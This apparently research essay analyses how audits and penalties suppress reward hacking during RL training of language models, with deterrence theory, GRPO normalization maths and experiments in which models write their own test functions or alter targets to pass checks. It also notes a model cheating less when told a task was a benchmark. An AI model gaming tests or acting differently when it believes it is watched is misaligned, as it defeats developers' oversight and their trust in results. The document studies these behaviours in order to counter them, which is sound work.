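A fair test of Becker's trade-off raises the chance of punishment and lowers its size so that the expected punishment stays the same. Durlauf and Nagin make this comparison in theory, and researchers can make it directly in laboratory experiments. In four experiments with 816 participants in total, frequent inspections with small fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same.

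One explanation is that people misjudge the odds. If someone treats a 1% chance of an audit as no chance, no fine will deter them. The National Institute of Justice likewise says that even draconian punishment is ineffective when offenders think they are unlikely to be caught. But mistaken beliefs can also strengthen deterrence. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2021) reports an experiment in which people lied less when they knew only the minimum fine than when they knew the full range of possible fines. The researchers link this to participants' beliefs about their own expected fine.

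Experience can produce the same pattern even if people start with accurate beliefs. Most people who face a rare, heavy fine can break the rules dozens of times without paying it, as with the LeetCode hacks audited 1% of the time. If they judge the risk by what has happened to them, they will conclude that breaking the rules is safe.

Speeding tickets provide some evidence of this kind of learning. A comparison of drivers just above and just below the speed that triggered a ticket found that a ticket reduced later speeding by about a third. More than doubling the fine had little additional effect.

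Discounting could help explain why long sentences add so little. Suppose that someone gives each future year 20% less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then has a weight of

$$1+0.8+0.8^2+0.8^3+0.8^4\approx3.4,$$

and a ten-year sentence has a weight of about 4.5. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only a third worse, while doubling the chance of receiving it makes the threat twice as bad. This argument doesn't apply to a fine that is due at once.

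Nagin also points to informal penalties, such as losing a job or the disapproval of friends, which can begin with an arrest whatever the sentence. If an arrest costs someone $4,000 in lost work and leads to a $1,000 fine, doubling the fine raises the expected cost by 20%, while doubling the chance of arrest doubles it.

Finally, people may doubt that the authorities will impose a very heavy penalty. Prosecution was possible in the Indonesian villages, but officials knew it was rare. Raising the maximum prison sentence would probably have changed little unless auditors also found better evidence.

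### How settled is this?

Some researchers doubt that punishment deters crime at all. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* calls the research on individual offenders largely inconclusive, because most studies find no benefit from harsher punishment and some find that it increases crime. The paper still ranks certainty above severity.

Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* attributes a more radical view to many criminologists: most people respond to neither certainty nor severity. In their view, law-abiding people obey because they think crime is wrong, and offenders follow the norms of their community. The audit experiments are strong evidence against applying this view to fraud, since randomly chosen officials and taxpayers behaved differently when the risk of an audit rose.

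The evidence that severity has little effect is weaker than the evidence that certainty deters. Most of the null results come from increasing penalties that were already heavy, and the California law did reduce arrests, though Nagin notes that its costs probably far exceeded its benefits. Certain detection also deters only if it leads to a consequence that people want to avoid. The evidence favors frequent checks with moderate penalties for human raters, and gives little reason to expect a 1% audit rate backed by a huge fine to work.

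### Announcements and experience

Announcing an audit can change behavior before anyone is penalized. Indonesian officials stole less before the final auditors arrived, and Danish taxpayers reported more income after reading a letter. Likewise, a developer who tells raters that re-checks start on Monday can expect some of them to take more care that morning.

A policy trained from scratch on rewards gets no warning of audits. If engineers raise the audit rate from zero to 28%, the policy's behavior doesn't change until an audit catches a hack and lowers the reward for it. A language model, however, can read a warning. In peralice's tests, a single line identifying a task as part of a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, so developers could try announcing audits in the prompt.

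## Whether gradient training responds to the expected penalty

Training may respond to the expected penalty even though the policy never observes the audit rate or the penalty, because each update combines the rewards of many sampled outputs. A huge penalty on one hack in a hundred could therefore have the same average effect as a moderate penalty on every second hack. Whether it does depends largely on whether the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as many versions of GRPO do. This division soon stops further increases in the penalty from making a difference, whereas the average update otherwise depends only on the expected penalty.

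### The average update

Take a batch of outputs that the policy has already sampled, and let $r_i^w$ be the cheap reward of output $i$. Auditors check a weak pass with probability $p_i$, and it gets the reward $c_i$ if they find that it is a hack. Suppose that advantages are only centered, so that $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. Li and colleagues prove that the average update then depends on the audit scheme only through the product $p_i(c_i - a)$ for each hack. The proof takes three lines:

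$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[r_i] &= r_i^w + p_i\,(c_i-a)\ \text{ for a hack, and } r_i^w \text{ for any other output},\\
\mathbb{E}[A_i] &= \mathbb{E}[r_i]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[r_j],\\
\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] &\propto \sum_i \mathbb{E}[A_i]\,u_i.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes output $i$ more likely. A hack loses $a - c_i$ with probability $p_i$, which gives the first line. The other two hold because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because audits don't affect $u_i$. The average update is the same whether auditors check whole groups or single outputs, as long as each hack's chance of an audit doesn't change.

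For the two LeetCode schemes that are equivalent under Becker's condition, the products are $0.5 \times (-2.5 - 3.5) = -3$ and $0.01 \times (-296.5 - 3.5) = -3$, so the average update is the same. An IPW penalty also gives the same average update as auditing every weak pass.

Becker's threshold also applies, in a slightly different form. If all the hacks in a group have the same expected reward, their average advantage is negative when that reward is below the average reward of the group's other outputs. Suppose a Countdown-Code group contains one hack, one correct answer and six failures. The seven other outputs have an average reward of 0.34, so with the reflected penalty of −0.8, the audit rate must exceed 43% to make the hack's average advantage negative. Becker's condition gives the same figure for a policy whose honest attempts succeed one time in seven. If the other outputs all fail,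 the audit rate must exceed 50%.

### Removing a push or reversing it

Now suppose auditors check every weak pass in a group and find that all of them are hacks. If the other outputs are ordinary failures, the audit multiplies every centered advantage by

$$-\frac{b-c}{a-b}.$$

With $c = b$, this is zero. The group no longer encourages hacking, but it doesn't discourage it either. With the reflected penalty, $c = 2b - a$, the factor is −1, so the group pushes against its hacks exactly as hard as it would have pushed toward them. In LeetCode, other values of $c$ give:

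| Reward for a caught hack | Centered advantages | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 0.5 ($c=b$) | × 0 | × 0 |
| −0.25 | × −0.25 | × −1 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | × −1 | × −1 |
| −11.5 | × −4 | × −1 |
| −296.5 | × −99 | × −1 |

With normalization, only the order of the rewards matters in such a group. A penalty that leaves caught hacks above failures has no effect, and any penalty that puts them below failures has the same effect regardless of its size. In one LeetCode run with normalization, low-pass auditing suppressed hacking with $c=-0.25$, as it had with $c=-2.5$.

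Removing a push and reversing it also have different effects when auditors check everything. In LeetCode, Li and colleagues audited every weak pass in three pairs of runs. With $c = b$, hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs in the last ten steps. With the reflected penalty, they disappeared in all three runs.

The hack rate understates how often the $c=b$ models still wrote their own tests. A LeetCode program that solves the problem but also defines its own version of the test function counts as correct and earns the full reward, which reinforces the habit. In the worst $c=b$ run, 43% of outputs defined their own tests, including 16% that were also correct. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12% did. On new problems, the $c=b$ models hacked 0.2% of the time on the easiest third and 4.5% on the hardest third, because the habit becomes a hack when the honest solution fails.

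Two studies of automatic monitors, which judge every output instead of a sample, also found that weak penalties fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the LeetCode environment and set the penalty at half, one or two times the 3.0 points for passing the tests, which gives $c$ values of 2.0, 0.5 and −2.5 for a flagged hack. Light, infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking, while heavier ones suppressed it more effectively.

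*hacktrace* (2026) describes a programming experiment that gave 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracted $\lambda\psi$, where $\psi$ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, a detected hack can still score higher than an honest failure. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passes were cheats. At $\lambda=0.5$, the cheating rate was 81% with one monitor and 53% with another, and at $\lambda=1$ it was 30–39% with the same two monitors.

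Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that make random mistakes, and the results broadly matched the expected value of hacking. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. This supports the expected-penalty view when penalties are frequent, but it is weak evidence about audits that catch one hack in a hundred rather than nine in ten.

### How normalization caps the penalty

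*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards adapts the step size to each prompt. When the policy nearly always fails on a prompt, the rewards vary little, so normalization enlarges the updates from the rare successes.

The same rescaling limits penalties. Within a group, normalized advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to $K-1$, whatever the rewards were. One output can therefore never have an advantage below

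$$-\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K},$$

which is −2.47 in a group of eight and −3.75 in a group of 16. As one output's reward falls toward minus infinity, its advantage approaches this limit and every other advantage approaches $+1/\sqrt K$. A very heavy penalty on one hack thus makes training treat all the other outputs as about equally good, including any hacks that the audit missed.

The consequence for rare audits is severe. Suppose a group contains one hack and $K-1$ failures. An uncaught hack has the highest possible advantage, and a caught one has the lowest possible as soon as $c$ is below $b$. The average is

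$$(1-2p)\,\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K},$$

which is negative only if $p$ exceeds 1/2. The penalty has dropped out. At an audit rate of 1%, the average push toward this hack is still 98% of what it would be without audits, even if a caught hack costs a million points. Li and colleagues prove a more general version for audits that check outputs independently. As $p$ approaches zero, the effect of audits on the expected hack mass also approaches zero, however large the penalty.

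*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in groups of two, the simplest case, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Normalization can also enlarge small differences. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), the reward included a small bonus for an agent's predictions of what it would observe next. Normalization canceled the bonus's scale, and the measured advantages were 5 to 9 in size. Groups pooled up to 200 steps, which limits the size of an advantage to about 14.

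Random outcomes cause another distortion. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that when models predicted chance events, normalization made GRPO overestimate the advantage of overconfident predictions. Without normalization, the gradient was approximately unbiased. A random audit also makes reward partly a matter of chance, so the bias isn't limited to Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Four hacks, one caught

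Li and colleagues work through an example with a group of eight Countdown-Code responses, four of them hacks and four failures. Auditors check each response that passes the weak test with probability 0.28. To bring the average reward for a hack to −0.8, the inverse-probability-weighting (IPW) formula gives a caught hack −5.94.

Without an audit, each of the group's four hacks has a normalized advantage of +0.94, and each failure has −0.94. If auditors catch one hack, its advantage falls to −2.42, but the other three still have +0.59 each, and each failure rises to +0.17. An infinite penalty would lower the caught hack's advantage only to −2.47. If auditors instead check the whole group and give each hack a reward of −0.8, each hack has an advantage of −0.94 and each failure has +0.94.

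The hack mass $J$ of the group, the sum of its hacks' advantages divided by eight, depends on how many hacks the auditors happen to catch:

| Hacks caught | Probability | $J$ with centered advantages | $J$ with normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

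With centered advantages, each catch lowers $J$ by the same amount, and the average $J$ is the same as under a full audit. With normalized advantages, the first catch lowers $J$ by 0.55, enough to make it slightly negative, but each later catch lowers it by only 0.12 to 0.14. The catches therefore don't offset the times when auditors catch nothing, and $J$ averages +0.016, compared with −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 without any audit. On average, the scheme almost cancels the push toward hacking instead of reversing it as intended.

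### Inverse-propensity penalties in practice

The experiments agree with the calculation. All the Countdown-Code runs started from a policy that hacked about a quarter of the time. For one random seed, the last ten of 40 steps looked like this:

| Scheme | Share of weak passes audited | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit, caught hacks get −0.8 | 100% | 0.1% | 48.1% |
| IPW aiming for −0.8, centered | 28% | 0.8% | 38.7% |
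| IPW aiming for −0.8, normalized | 28% | 19.1% | 42.5% |
| IPW aiming for $c=b$, centered | 28% | 14.7% | 36.6% |
| Low-pass auditing, caught hacks get −0.8 | 28% | 0.1% | 43.2% |

With centered advantages, IPW penalties suppressed hacks about as well as a full audit, and hacking ended below 1% in all three seeds. In the one run with normalization added, hacking ended at 19.06%. Aiming for $c=b$ also left many hacks, as expected when a hack does no worse on average than a failure.

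But matching the average update did not produce the same result. On new problems, the policies trained with centered IPW were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than those trained with low-pass auditing, which is biased but uses smaller penalties. In the worst seed, accuracy was about 41% with centered IPW and 52% with low-pass auditing.

Part of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit. With IPW, 3.3–13.9% of answers were unfinished, compared with 0.2–1.6% with low-pass auditing. But letting the unfinished answers continue to twice the limit made only nine of 1,779 correct. Among answers in a readable final form, low-pass auditing still led by 4.5 to 5.9 points.

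A full audit with the reflected penalty stayed within about two points of low-pass auditing on new problems in all three seeds, so the direction IPW is meant to follow is not what lowers accuracy. The randomness of the audits probably causes the loss, though Li and colleagues couldn't identify which part of it is responsible. Without normalization, low-pass auditing had training correctness 4 to 11 points higher, with longer answers, so normalization was not what kept its accuracy up.

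### Amplifying the advantage instead of the reward

Developers who want to keep normalization can apply the correction after it. In a method by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, auditors check a whole group with probability $q$ and compute its advantages twice, once from the cheap rewards and once from the audited ones. The corrected advantage is

$$\hat A_i = A_i^{\text{cheap}} + \frac{Z}{q}\left(A_i^{\text{audited}} - A_i^{\text{cheap}}\right),$$

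where $Z$ is 1 if auditors check the group and 0 if they don't. Its average is the fully audited advantage, because the amplification by $1/q$ comes after normalization and normalization can't undo it.

In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs, this method reduced hacking to between 0.35% and 2.19%. In LeetCode, hacking ended at 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16%. But the method shares IPW's weakness, and in Countdown-Code it ended 8.0 to 11.5 points below low-pass auditing on new problems.

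A LeetCode experiment with scarce audits compares the two kinds of amplification more directly. With low-pass auditing of only 10% of weak passes, the reflected penalty of −2.5 failed to suppress hacking. When the researchers raised the penalty to −11.5, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20 but rose to 10.2% by the end, and it reached 44.9% within ten steps when they continued the run with a fresh optimizer. When they instead kept the penalty at −2.5 and multiplied the audited groups' change in advantages by 3.1, hacking ended at 0.04%. Each amplified scheme had a single run, but the difference is large and is what one would expect from the cap on normalized advantages.

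### Runs that met the deterrence threshold

Li and colleagues also trained LeetCode policies with random audits of 40% of weak passes and a penalty of −11.5. A hack then earned

$$0.6 \times 3.5 + 0.4 \times (-11.5) = -2.5$$

on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5. At this audit rate, any penalty at or below −4 meets Becker's threshold, so a calculating offender would stop hacking even on problems it couldn't solve.

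Only one of the four runs suppressed hacking. In that run and one other, auditors checked each weak pass independently, but in the other run hacking rose to 13.7%. In the remaining two runs, auditors checked whole groups, and hacking persisted.

If the only passes in a group are hacks, whole-group audits reverse the group's push 40% of the time and leave it unchanged 60% of the time. The average is still a fifth of the original push toward hacking, whatever the size of the penalty. Groups that also contain correct answers bring the total down, but $J$ was still only −0.002, practically zero, on the researchers' sample of about 1,000 prompts. Checking outputs independently spreads the catches over more groups, and $J$ was then −0.067.

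Independent and whole-group audits would have produced the same average update with centered advantages, but with normalization, late hacking was 39 and 32 points lower when auditors checked outputs independently. These results don't show that independent checks are better in general. At a mild penalty of zero, whole-group audits had slightly less hacking on average, although the difference could have been due to chance.

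### Forecasting from the hack mass

$J$ accounts for the cap because it uses the advantages that training will apply. Its sign correctly forecast the outcome of 33 of the 39 runs, including all 13 LeetCode runs in the main comparison and its references.

Three of the six errors came from the runs at $p=0.4$. In two of those, $J$ was so close to zero that its sign meant little. The other three runs narrowly missed their thresholds. Two that should have fallen below 2% hacking ended at 2.19% and 3.44%, and one that should have stayed above 10% ended at 7.9%.

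$J$ describes a single moment in training, so predictions based on it can become wrong as training continues. When the run continued with 10% audits and a penalty of −11.5, hacking rose to about 40%, although the forecast from $J$ was that it would stay below 10%. $J$ also includes only the advantages of hacks, while the change in hacking depends on the gradient directions of every output and on the optimizer. An audit scheme can therefore fail even if it has the right expected penalty and a negative $J$.

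### Rare penalties are noisy

Removing normalization restores the average but exposes training to the full size of each penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the effect by training a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model without normalization against a small reward model. They used the average of two stronger reward models as ground truth. An audit replaced the small model's reward for an output with the ground-truth reward. If the small model's reward had been too high by more than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted a fine of $F$ times the excess.

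The researchers kept $p \times F$ at 1 and varied how they divided it. AI judges then compared each trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning:

| Audit rate $p$ | Fine multiplier $F$ | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 66.6% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 70.9% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 71.4% |

The win rate rose by about 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5) for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, whereas Becker's model predicts no change. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined outputs dominated some updates.

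The policy responded to the rare fines. Without audits, 41% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in true reward. That share fell to 20% with 2% audits and to 21% with 5% audits. The rare fines therefore reduced exploitation of the reward model about as much as the smaller, more frequent fines, but did not improve the responses as much.

More frequent audits also put more true rewards into training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. When the researchers removed the fine at $p=0.05$, the model won 68.0% of comparisons. True rewards alone therefore added 1.4 points, less than half of the 3.7-point difference between the 2% and 5% schemes. The researchers didn't run the same check at 20%, where the contribution could be larger. The experiment also covers only one small model and a reward for general response quality, not a discrete hack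 like rewriting a test.

The result resembles the finding that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, but the explanation is different. It arises because a few extreme penalties outweigh everything else in the policy's training updates, not because the policy misestimates the odds of an audit.

### Clipping and adaptive optimizers

The proof about average updates concerns the raw gradient, but training software usually changes the gradient before applying it. In both of Li and colleagues' environments, the software scaled down any gradient above a fixed size. This *gradient clipping* prevents one unusual batch from ruining the policy, but it can also shrink the update from a batch with a rare, deliberately enormous penalty.

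Suppose 99 batches each push a parameter toward hacking by 1, and an audit in the hundredth pushes it back by 99. The average push is zero. If clipping limits every push to 10, the total over the 100 batches is 99 − 10 = 89 toward hacking. If the batches instead alternated between pushing the parameter by 1 toward hacking and by 1 away from it, the average would also be zero, and clipping would not change it.

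A different kind of clipping applies when training takes several updates from one batch, as the Countdown-Code runs did. Once these updates have lowered the probability of a penalized word by about 20%, GRPO's usual objective stops pushing it down, however large the penalty.

Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW also weaken the penalty, though less obviously. They divide each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its recent squared gradients, so a huge penalty raises that average and shrinks its own step. With the running average that Li and colleagues used in LeetCode, and ignoring momentum, the single push of −99 in the example above would produce a step of about −7.9, while the steps from the 99 small pushes would add up to about +10.3. Even without clipping, the penalty would cancel only about three quarters of the reinforcement.

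Moya and colleagues similarly warn that the guarantees of their projected correction can fail with finite samples, ordinary optimizers or steps that aren't very small. These effects don't always favor hacking, but a scheme with rare, large penalties depends much more on the optimizer's details than one with frequent, moderate penalties.

### What the policy never samples

Unlike a person, who can decide against a crime that nobody around them has ever committed, a policy learns from the penalty for a hack only after it has produced the hack and an audit has caught it. This may never happen if hacks and audits are both rare.

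Suppose one output in 10,000 is a hack and auditors check 1% of weak passes. A run of 10,240 outputs, the length of the arithmetic-puzzle run, would contain about one hack, and auditors would have about a 1% chance of catching it. The average penalty over many such runs would match the expected penalty, but in nearly all of them auditors would apply no penalty and any hack would receive its full reward.

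A penalty can favor honesty over hacking only if the group contains at least one honest output, even a failed one. If all 16 outputs in a group are hacks, their advantages add up to zero whichever ones the auditors catch, with or without normalization. Penalizing one hack raises the advantages of the others, and if the hacks are near-copies of each other, the resulting updates largely cancel. A human offender facing the same fine could switch to honest work without having tried it recently.

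Timing makes this worse. The proof assumes a fixed policy and averages over all possible audit results for one batch. In a real run, the policy changes after every batch in response to the rewards so far. At an audit rate of 1%, an average of 99 hacks earn the full reward before auditors catch the first one, and by then hacking may already be common.

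## Random against targeted selection in experiments

Once hacking has begun, developers who can run only a few audits must choose which outputs to check. Li and colleagues compared low-pass auditing with random auditing at the same penalty and audit rate. Low-pass auditing eliminated hacking, while random auditing did little to reduce it. But random audits were unlikely to work at such a low rate with that penalty, so the result is weaker evidence against random selection than it appears. Random selection is still the better way to measure how common hacks are.

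### Same penalty, different outputs

The main test trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems. Every run started from the same checkpoint, where 24.2% of outputs were hacks, and continued for 40 steps, each with 16 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. The audit budget covered 33% of the weak passes. Each problem's real test suite supplied the ground truth, and caught hacks received the reflected penalty of −2.5.

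The researchers spent this budget in three ways: on the groups with the fewest weak passes, on whole groups in random order, and on single weak passes picked at random. Each version had three runs with different random seeds, and one further run had no audits. In the last ten steps, the results were:

| Outputs audited | Hacks | Outputs that defined their own tests | Average labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|
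| Groups with the fewest weak passes | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 1,353 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 84–95% | 2,575 |
| Random single outputs | 46–56% | 91–93% | about 2,650 |
| None | 53% | 98% | 0 |

Low-pass auditing removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many labels as either random method, because its label budget was a share of the weak passes, and there were fewer weak passes once the hacks were gone.

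The difference carried over to new problems. Models trained with random group audits hacked 49–62% of the time, up from 14.9% at the starting checkpoint, while models trained with low-pass audits hacked at most 0.3% of the time. Both kinds of model solved about the same share of problems.

Models trained with random group audits seem to have defined their own tests in case their solutions were wrong. On another set of problems, 98.6% of their outputs for the easiest third and 94.0% for the hardest third defined their own tests. Only 1.9% of outputs for the easiest third were hacks, because the solutions were usually correct anyway, compared with 31.8% for the hardest third.

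In the first five steps, while the runs were still similar, 55–63% of the labels spent on low-pass groups caught a hack, compared with 44–46% of those spent on random groups. That difference is too small to explain such different outcomes by itself. The hacks in low-pass groups also had larger advantages, so each catch reversed a stronger training signal in favor of hacking.

In Countdown-Code, the researchers ran one seed of random group audits, with 28% of weak passes audited and a penalty of −0.8. Hacks made up 50.1% of outputs in the last ten steps, compared with 0.08% under low-pass auditing, and the run used 69% more labels. This time random auditing also ended with accuracy 5.3 percentage points lower on new problems, possibly because a Countdown-Code model usually hacks by changing the target instead of solving the puzzle, while a LeetCode program can define its own tests and still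 solve the problem.

### Should random audits have worked?

Deterrence theory would have predicted that the random audits wouldn't deter hacking, because with the reflected penalty they do so only if $p$ is at least 0.5. The rewards in the paper imply that a LeetCode hack at $p = 0.33$ still earned about 1 point more than a failure on average. In the Countdown-Code run, $p$ was even lower, at 0.28.

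The threshold is normally lower on problems that the policy can often solve, because a hack then replaces an honest attempt that might have succeeded. This doesn't apply on LeetCode, where a program can attempt an honest solution and also define its own tests. Defining the tests loses nothing if the solution is correct, and raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.5 if it is wrong. The policy therefore had a reason to define its own tests on every problem, and it did so on nearly all of them.

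Low-pass auditing has the same overall audit rate but concentrates the audits in selected groups, where an uncaught hack gains the most. It checks every weak pass in those groups, so the audit rate there is well above the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that targeted audits can work even when the same number of audits, spread evenly, would be too few. It doesn't show that random audits fail in general.

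Li and colleagues' other runs show that random audits can work with a stronger correction, such as amplified advantages in LeetCode or IPW penalties with centered advantages in Countdown-Code. But both corrections lowered accuracy in Countdown-Code. Raising the penalty alone is less reliable when training normalizes the advantages.

### When targeting wasn't enough

Low-pass selection made no difference when the penalty was too mild. In single LeetCode runs, the researchers audited a fixed number of groups at each step and varied the reward for a caught hack:

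| Groups audited at each step | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks, last ten steps | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random | 0.5 ($c=b$) | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest weak passes | 0.5 ($c=b$) | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest weak passes | −2.5 (reflected) | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All 16 | 0.5 ($c=b$) | 3.1% | 5,161 |

With $c=b$, auditing the lowest-pass groups was no better than auditing random ones. The audits canceled the push toward hacking in the groups they covered but didn't reverse it, while hacks in the other groups kept their full reward. Changing the penalty but keeping the same rule for choosing groups almost eliminated hacking. This also worked better than auditing everything with $c=b$, and it used about a third of the labels.

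The main test includes the remaining combination, random groups with the reflected penalty, which also failed. At these budgets, developers needed both targeting and the penalty.

Finer targeting can also give worse results. In a comparison that started from a later checkpoint, with an audit rate of 20%, the flexible rule that audited parts of groups kept the hack mass $J$ lower than low-pass auditing did but left more hacking. From the usual starting point, the flexible rule also did worse at first, but hacking then disappeared under both rules.

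To see how much chance mattered, the researchers reshuffled which of a group's hacks received the penalty and measured how the push on hacking changed. The typical change was 0.85 times the size of the average push in one set of batches and 2.2 times in another. Under low-pass auditing there was no change, because every hack in an audited group receives the same penalty. The researchers couldn't tell whether the noise from chance selection caused the worse result.

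In another Countdown-Code run with low-pass audits, the researchers dropped every unaudited group from training to test whether the policy could learn from the audited groups alone. Hacking and correctness during training matched those under ordinary low-pass auditing, but outputs in the last ten steps averaged 1,148 tokens instead of 749. On new problems, 34.4% of outputs gave no answer, almost always because they had reached the length limit. Evidently, groups that are not worth auditing can still be useful for training.

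### Why Sakib and colleagues prefer the opposite order

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, whose method for correcting group advantages was used in the successful random audits in LeetCode, recommend starting with the groups that have the *most* passes. According to Li and colleagues, their October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*, is about coding agents, where the ground truth is a full test suite. They studied how precisely a limited number of full-suite checks could estimate the training signal, using a fixed set of attempts at software tasks and without training a model.

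Their method audits group $g$ with probability $q_g$ and multiplies the resulting change in its advantages by $1/q_g$. Let $s_g$ be the size of that change, which is the corrective advantage gap from the CARE method. Random selection then adds a variance of

$$\frac{1-q_g}{q_g}\,s_g^2.$$

For a precise estimate, audits should therefore go where the gap is likely to be large. This can favor groups with many passes, because there are more verdicts an audit could overturn. If each weak pass independently has a 10% chance of being a hack, a group with 12 passes has a 72% chance of containing at least one, compared with 10% for a group with one pass.

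Cost favors the opposite order, since auditing 12 passes takes 12 times as many labels as auditing one. If $k_g$ is the number of weak passes in a group, minimizing the total variance for a fixed number of labels gives

$$q_g \propto \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{k_g}},$$

up to a maximum of 1. In practice the developer doesn't know $s_g$ before the audit and would use its root-mean-square value for similar groups.

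In the simple case where a group's passes are either all hacks or all correct, the gap with normalized advantages is the same for every all-hack group that also contains failures. If $\rho_k$ is the probability that the passes in a group with $k$ passes are all hacks, the best audit probability is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_k/k}$. Groups with more passes should therefore be audited more often only if $\rho_k$ rises faster than $k$. For example, a group with eight passes should be audited more often than a group with two only if its passes are more than four times as likely to be all hacks.

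Low-pass auditing is instead meant to reverse as much of the push toward hacking as possible. An error in a 12-pass group may make the estimate of the training signal less precise, but each hack in that group has only a small advantage. A lone hack among 15 failures has the largest possible advantage, so catching it helps training most.

The two aims can still lead to the same order. Li and colleagues also tried Sakib and colleagues' correction in Countdown-Code, using audit probabilities chosen to reduce its variance. These *fell* as the number of passes rose, with a floor of 0.1. Compared with auditing every group with equal probability, this lowered hacking at the end of training from 2.19% to 0.27% and raised accuracy on new problems by 6.8 points. The model was 1.2 points less accurate than one trained with low-pass auditing, a gap that could be due to chance.

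This was a single run, and choosing the probabilities required true labels for 5,250 weak passes, in addition to the 1,498 labels used in training. But it suggests that much of the accuracy lost with random audits comes from how developers distribute them, and that the better of the two orders for estimation depends on the task.

### Measuring how common hacks are

The audits that suppress hacking best can misstate how much hacking there is. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, low-pass audits caught a hack 10 to 17 percentage points more often than random group audits did. A developer who used the low-pass rate to estimate the share of hacks among all weak passes would have overestimated that share by about the same amount. If hacking later moved into groups with many passes, low-pass audits could underestimate the share.

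Weighting the results can't fix this because, as Moya and colleagues note, it works only if every accepted output has some chance of being audited, and outputs in groups with many passes may have none. The Countdown-Code run with a floor of 0.1 shows how developers can favor some groups and still meet this requirement.

Tax authorities have long faced the same conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Enforcement audits targeted returns that were likely to understate the tax owed. Research audits covered about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within categories such as income level. The IRS used only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train the model that chose targets for enforcement.

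Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They took research audits from 2006 to 2014, where the true adjustment to each return was already known, and simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The first two years' choices were random, to give the prediction model something to learn from. They repeated the simulation 20 times for each method:

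| Selection | Underreported tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

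Pure targeting found more than three times as much money as random selection, but its estimate of average underreporting was biased by 16.4%. Including some randomly selected tax returns removed more than half of this bias and reduced the money found only slightly.

The researchers' own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, then selects at random within each bin, taking more returns from the riskier bins. Because each return has a known chance of selection, weighting the results by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate. The method found almost as much money as pure targeting.

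But unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. Combining the bias and the standard deviation in the table gives a typical error of about 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for pure targeting, 15% for random selection and 10% for targeting with some random returns. The last method has the smallest error because its estimate comes from a model that reuses data from earlier years.

Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates unacceptable for many government purposes if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. Developers have some reason to agree, since averaging repeated measurements tends to reduce random error but not a consistent bias. But for a single decision about one training run, a slightly biased estimate could be more useful than a very noisy one.

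### When the errors move

The tax simulation used old returns, so taxpayers couldn't change their behavior in response to the audits. But a policy changes during training, and it may learn new hacks in cases where the cheap feedback used to be reliable.

Gupta (2026) simulated a hidden change of this kind in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, a study of what companies can learn about their customers from the choices of the customers' AI shopping agents. In a preliminary test, a prediction based on the visible records estimated the difference in value to customers between two versions of a product. Audits of about 100 of the 4,000 synthetic records then corrected this estimate, using inverse-propensity weights. When the true difference shifted from 0.0065 to −0.104, the visible records did not change, so the uncorrected estimate stayed at 0.0105.

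Over 1,000 repetitions, three ways of choosing the audits gave these results:

| Audit selection | Typical error | How often a 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| More audits where past errors were large | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniform | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
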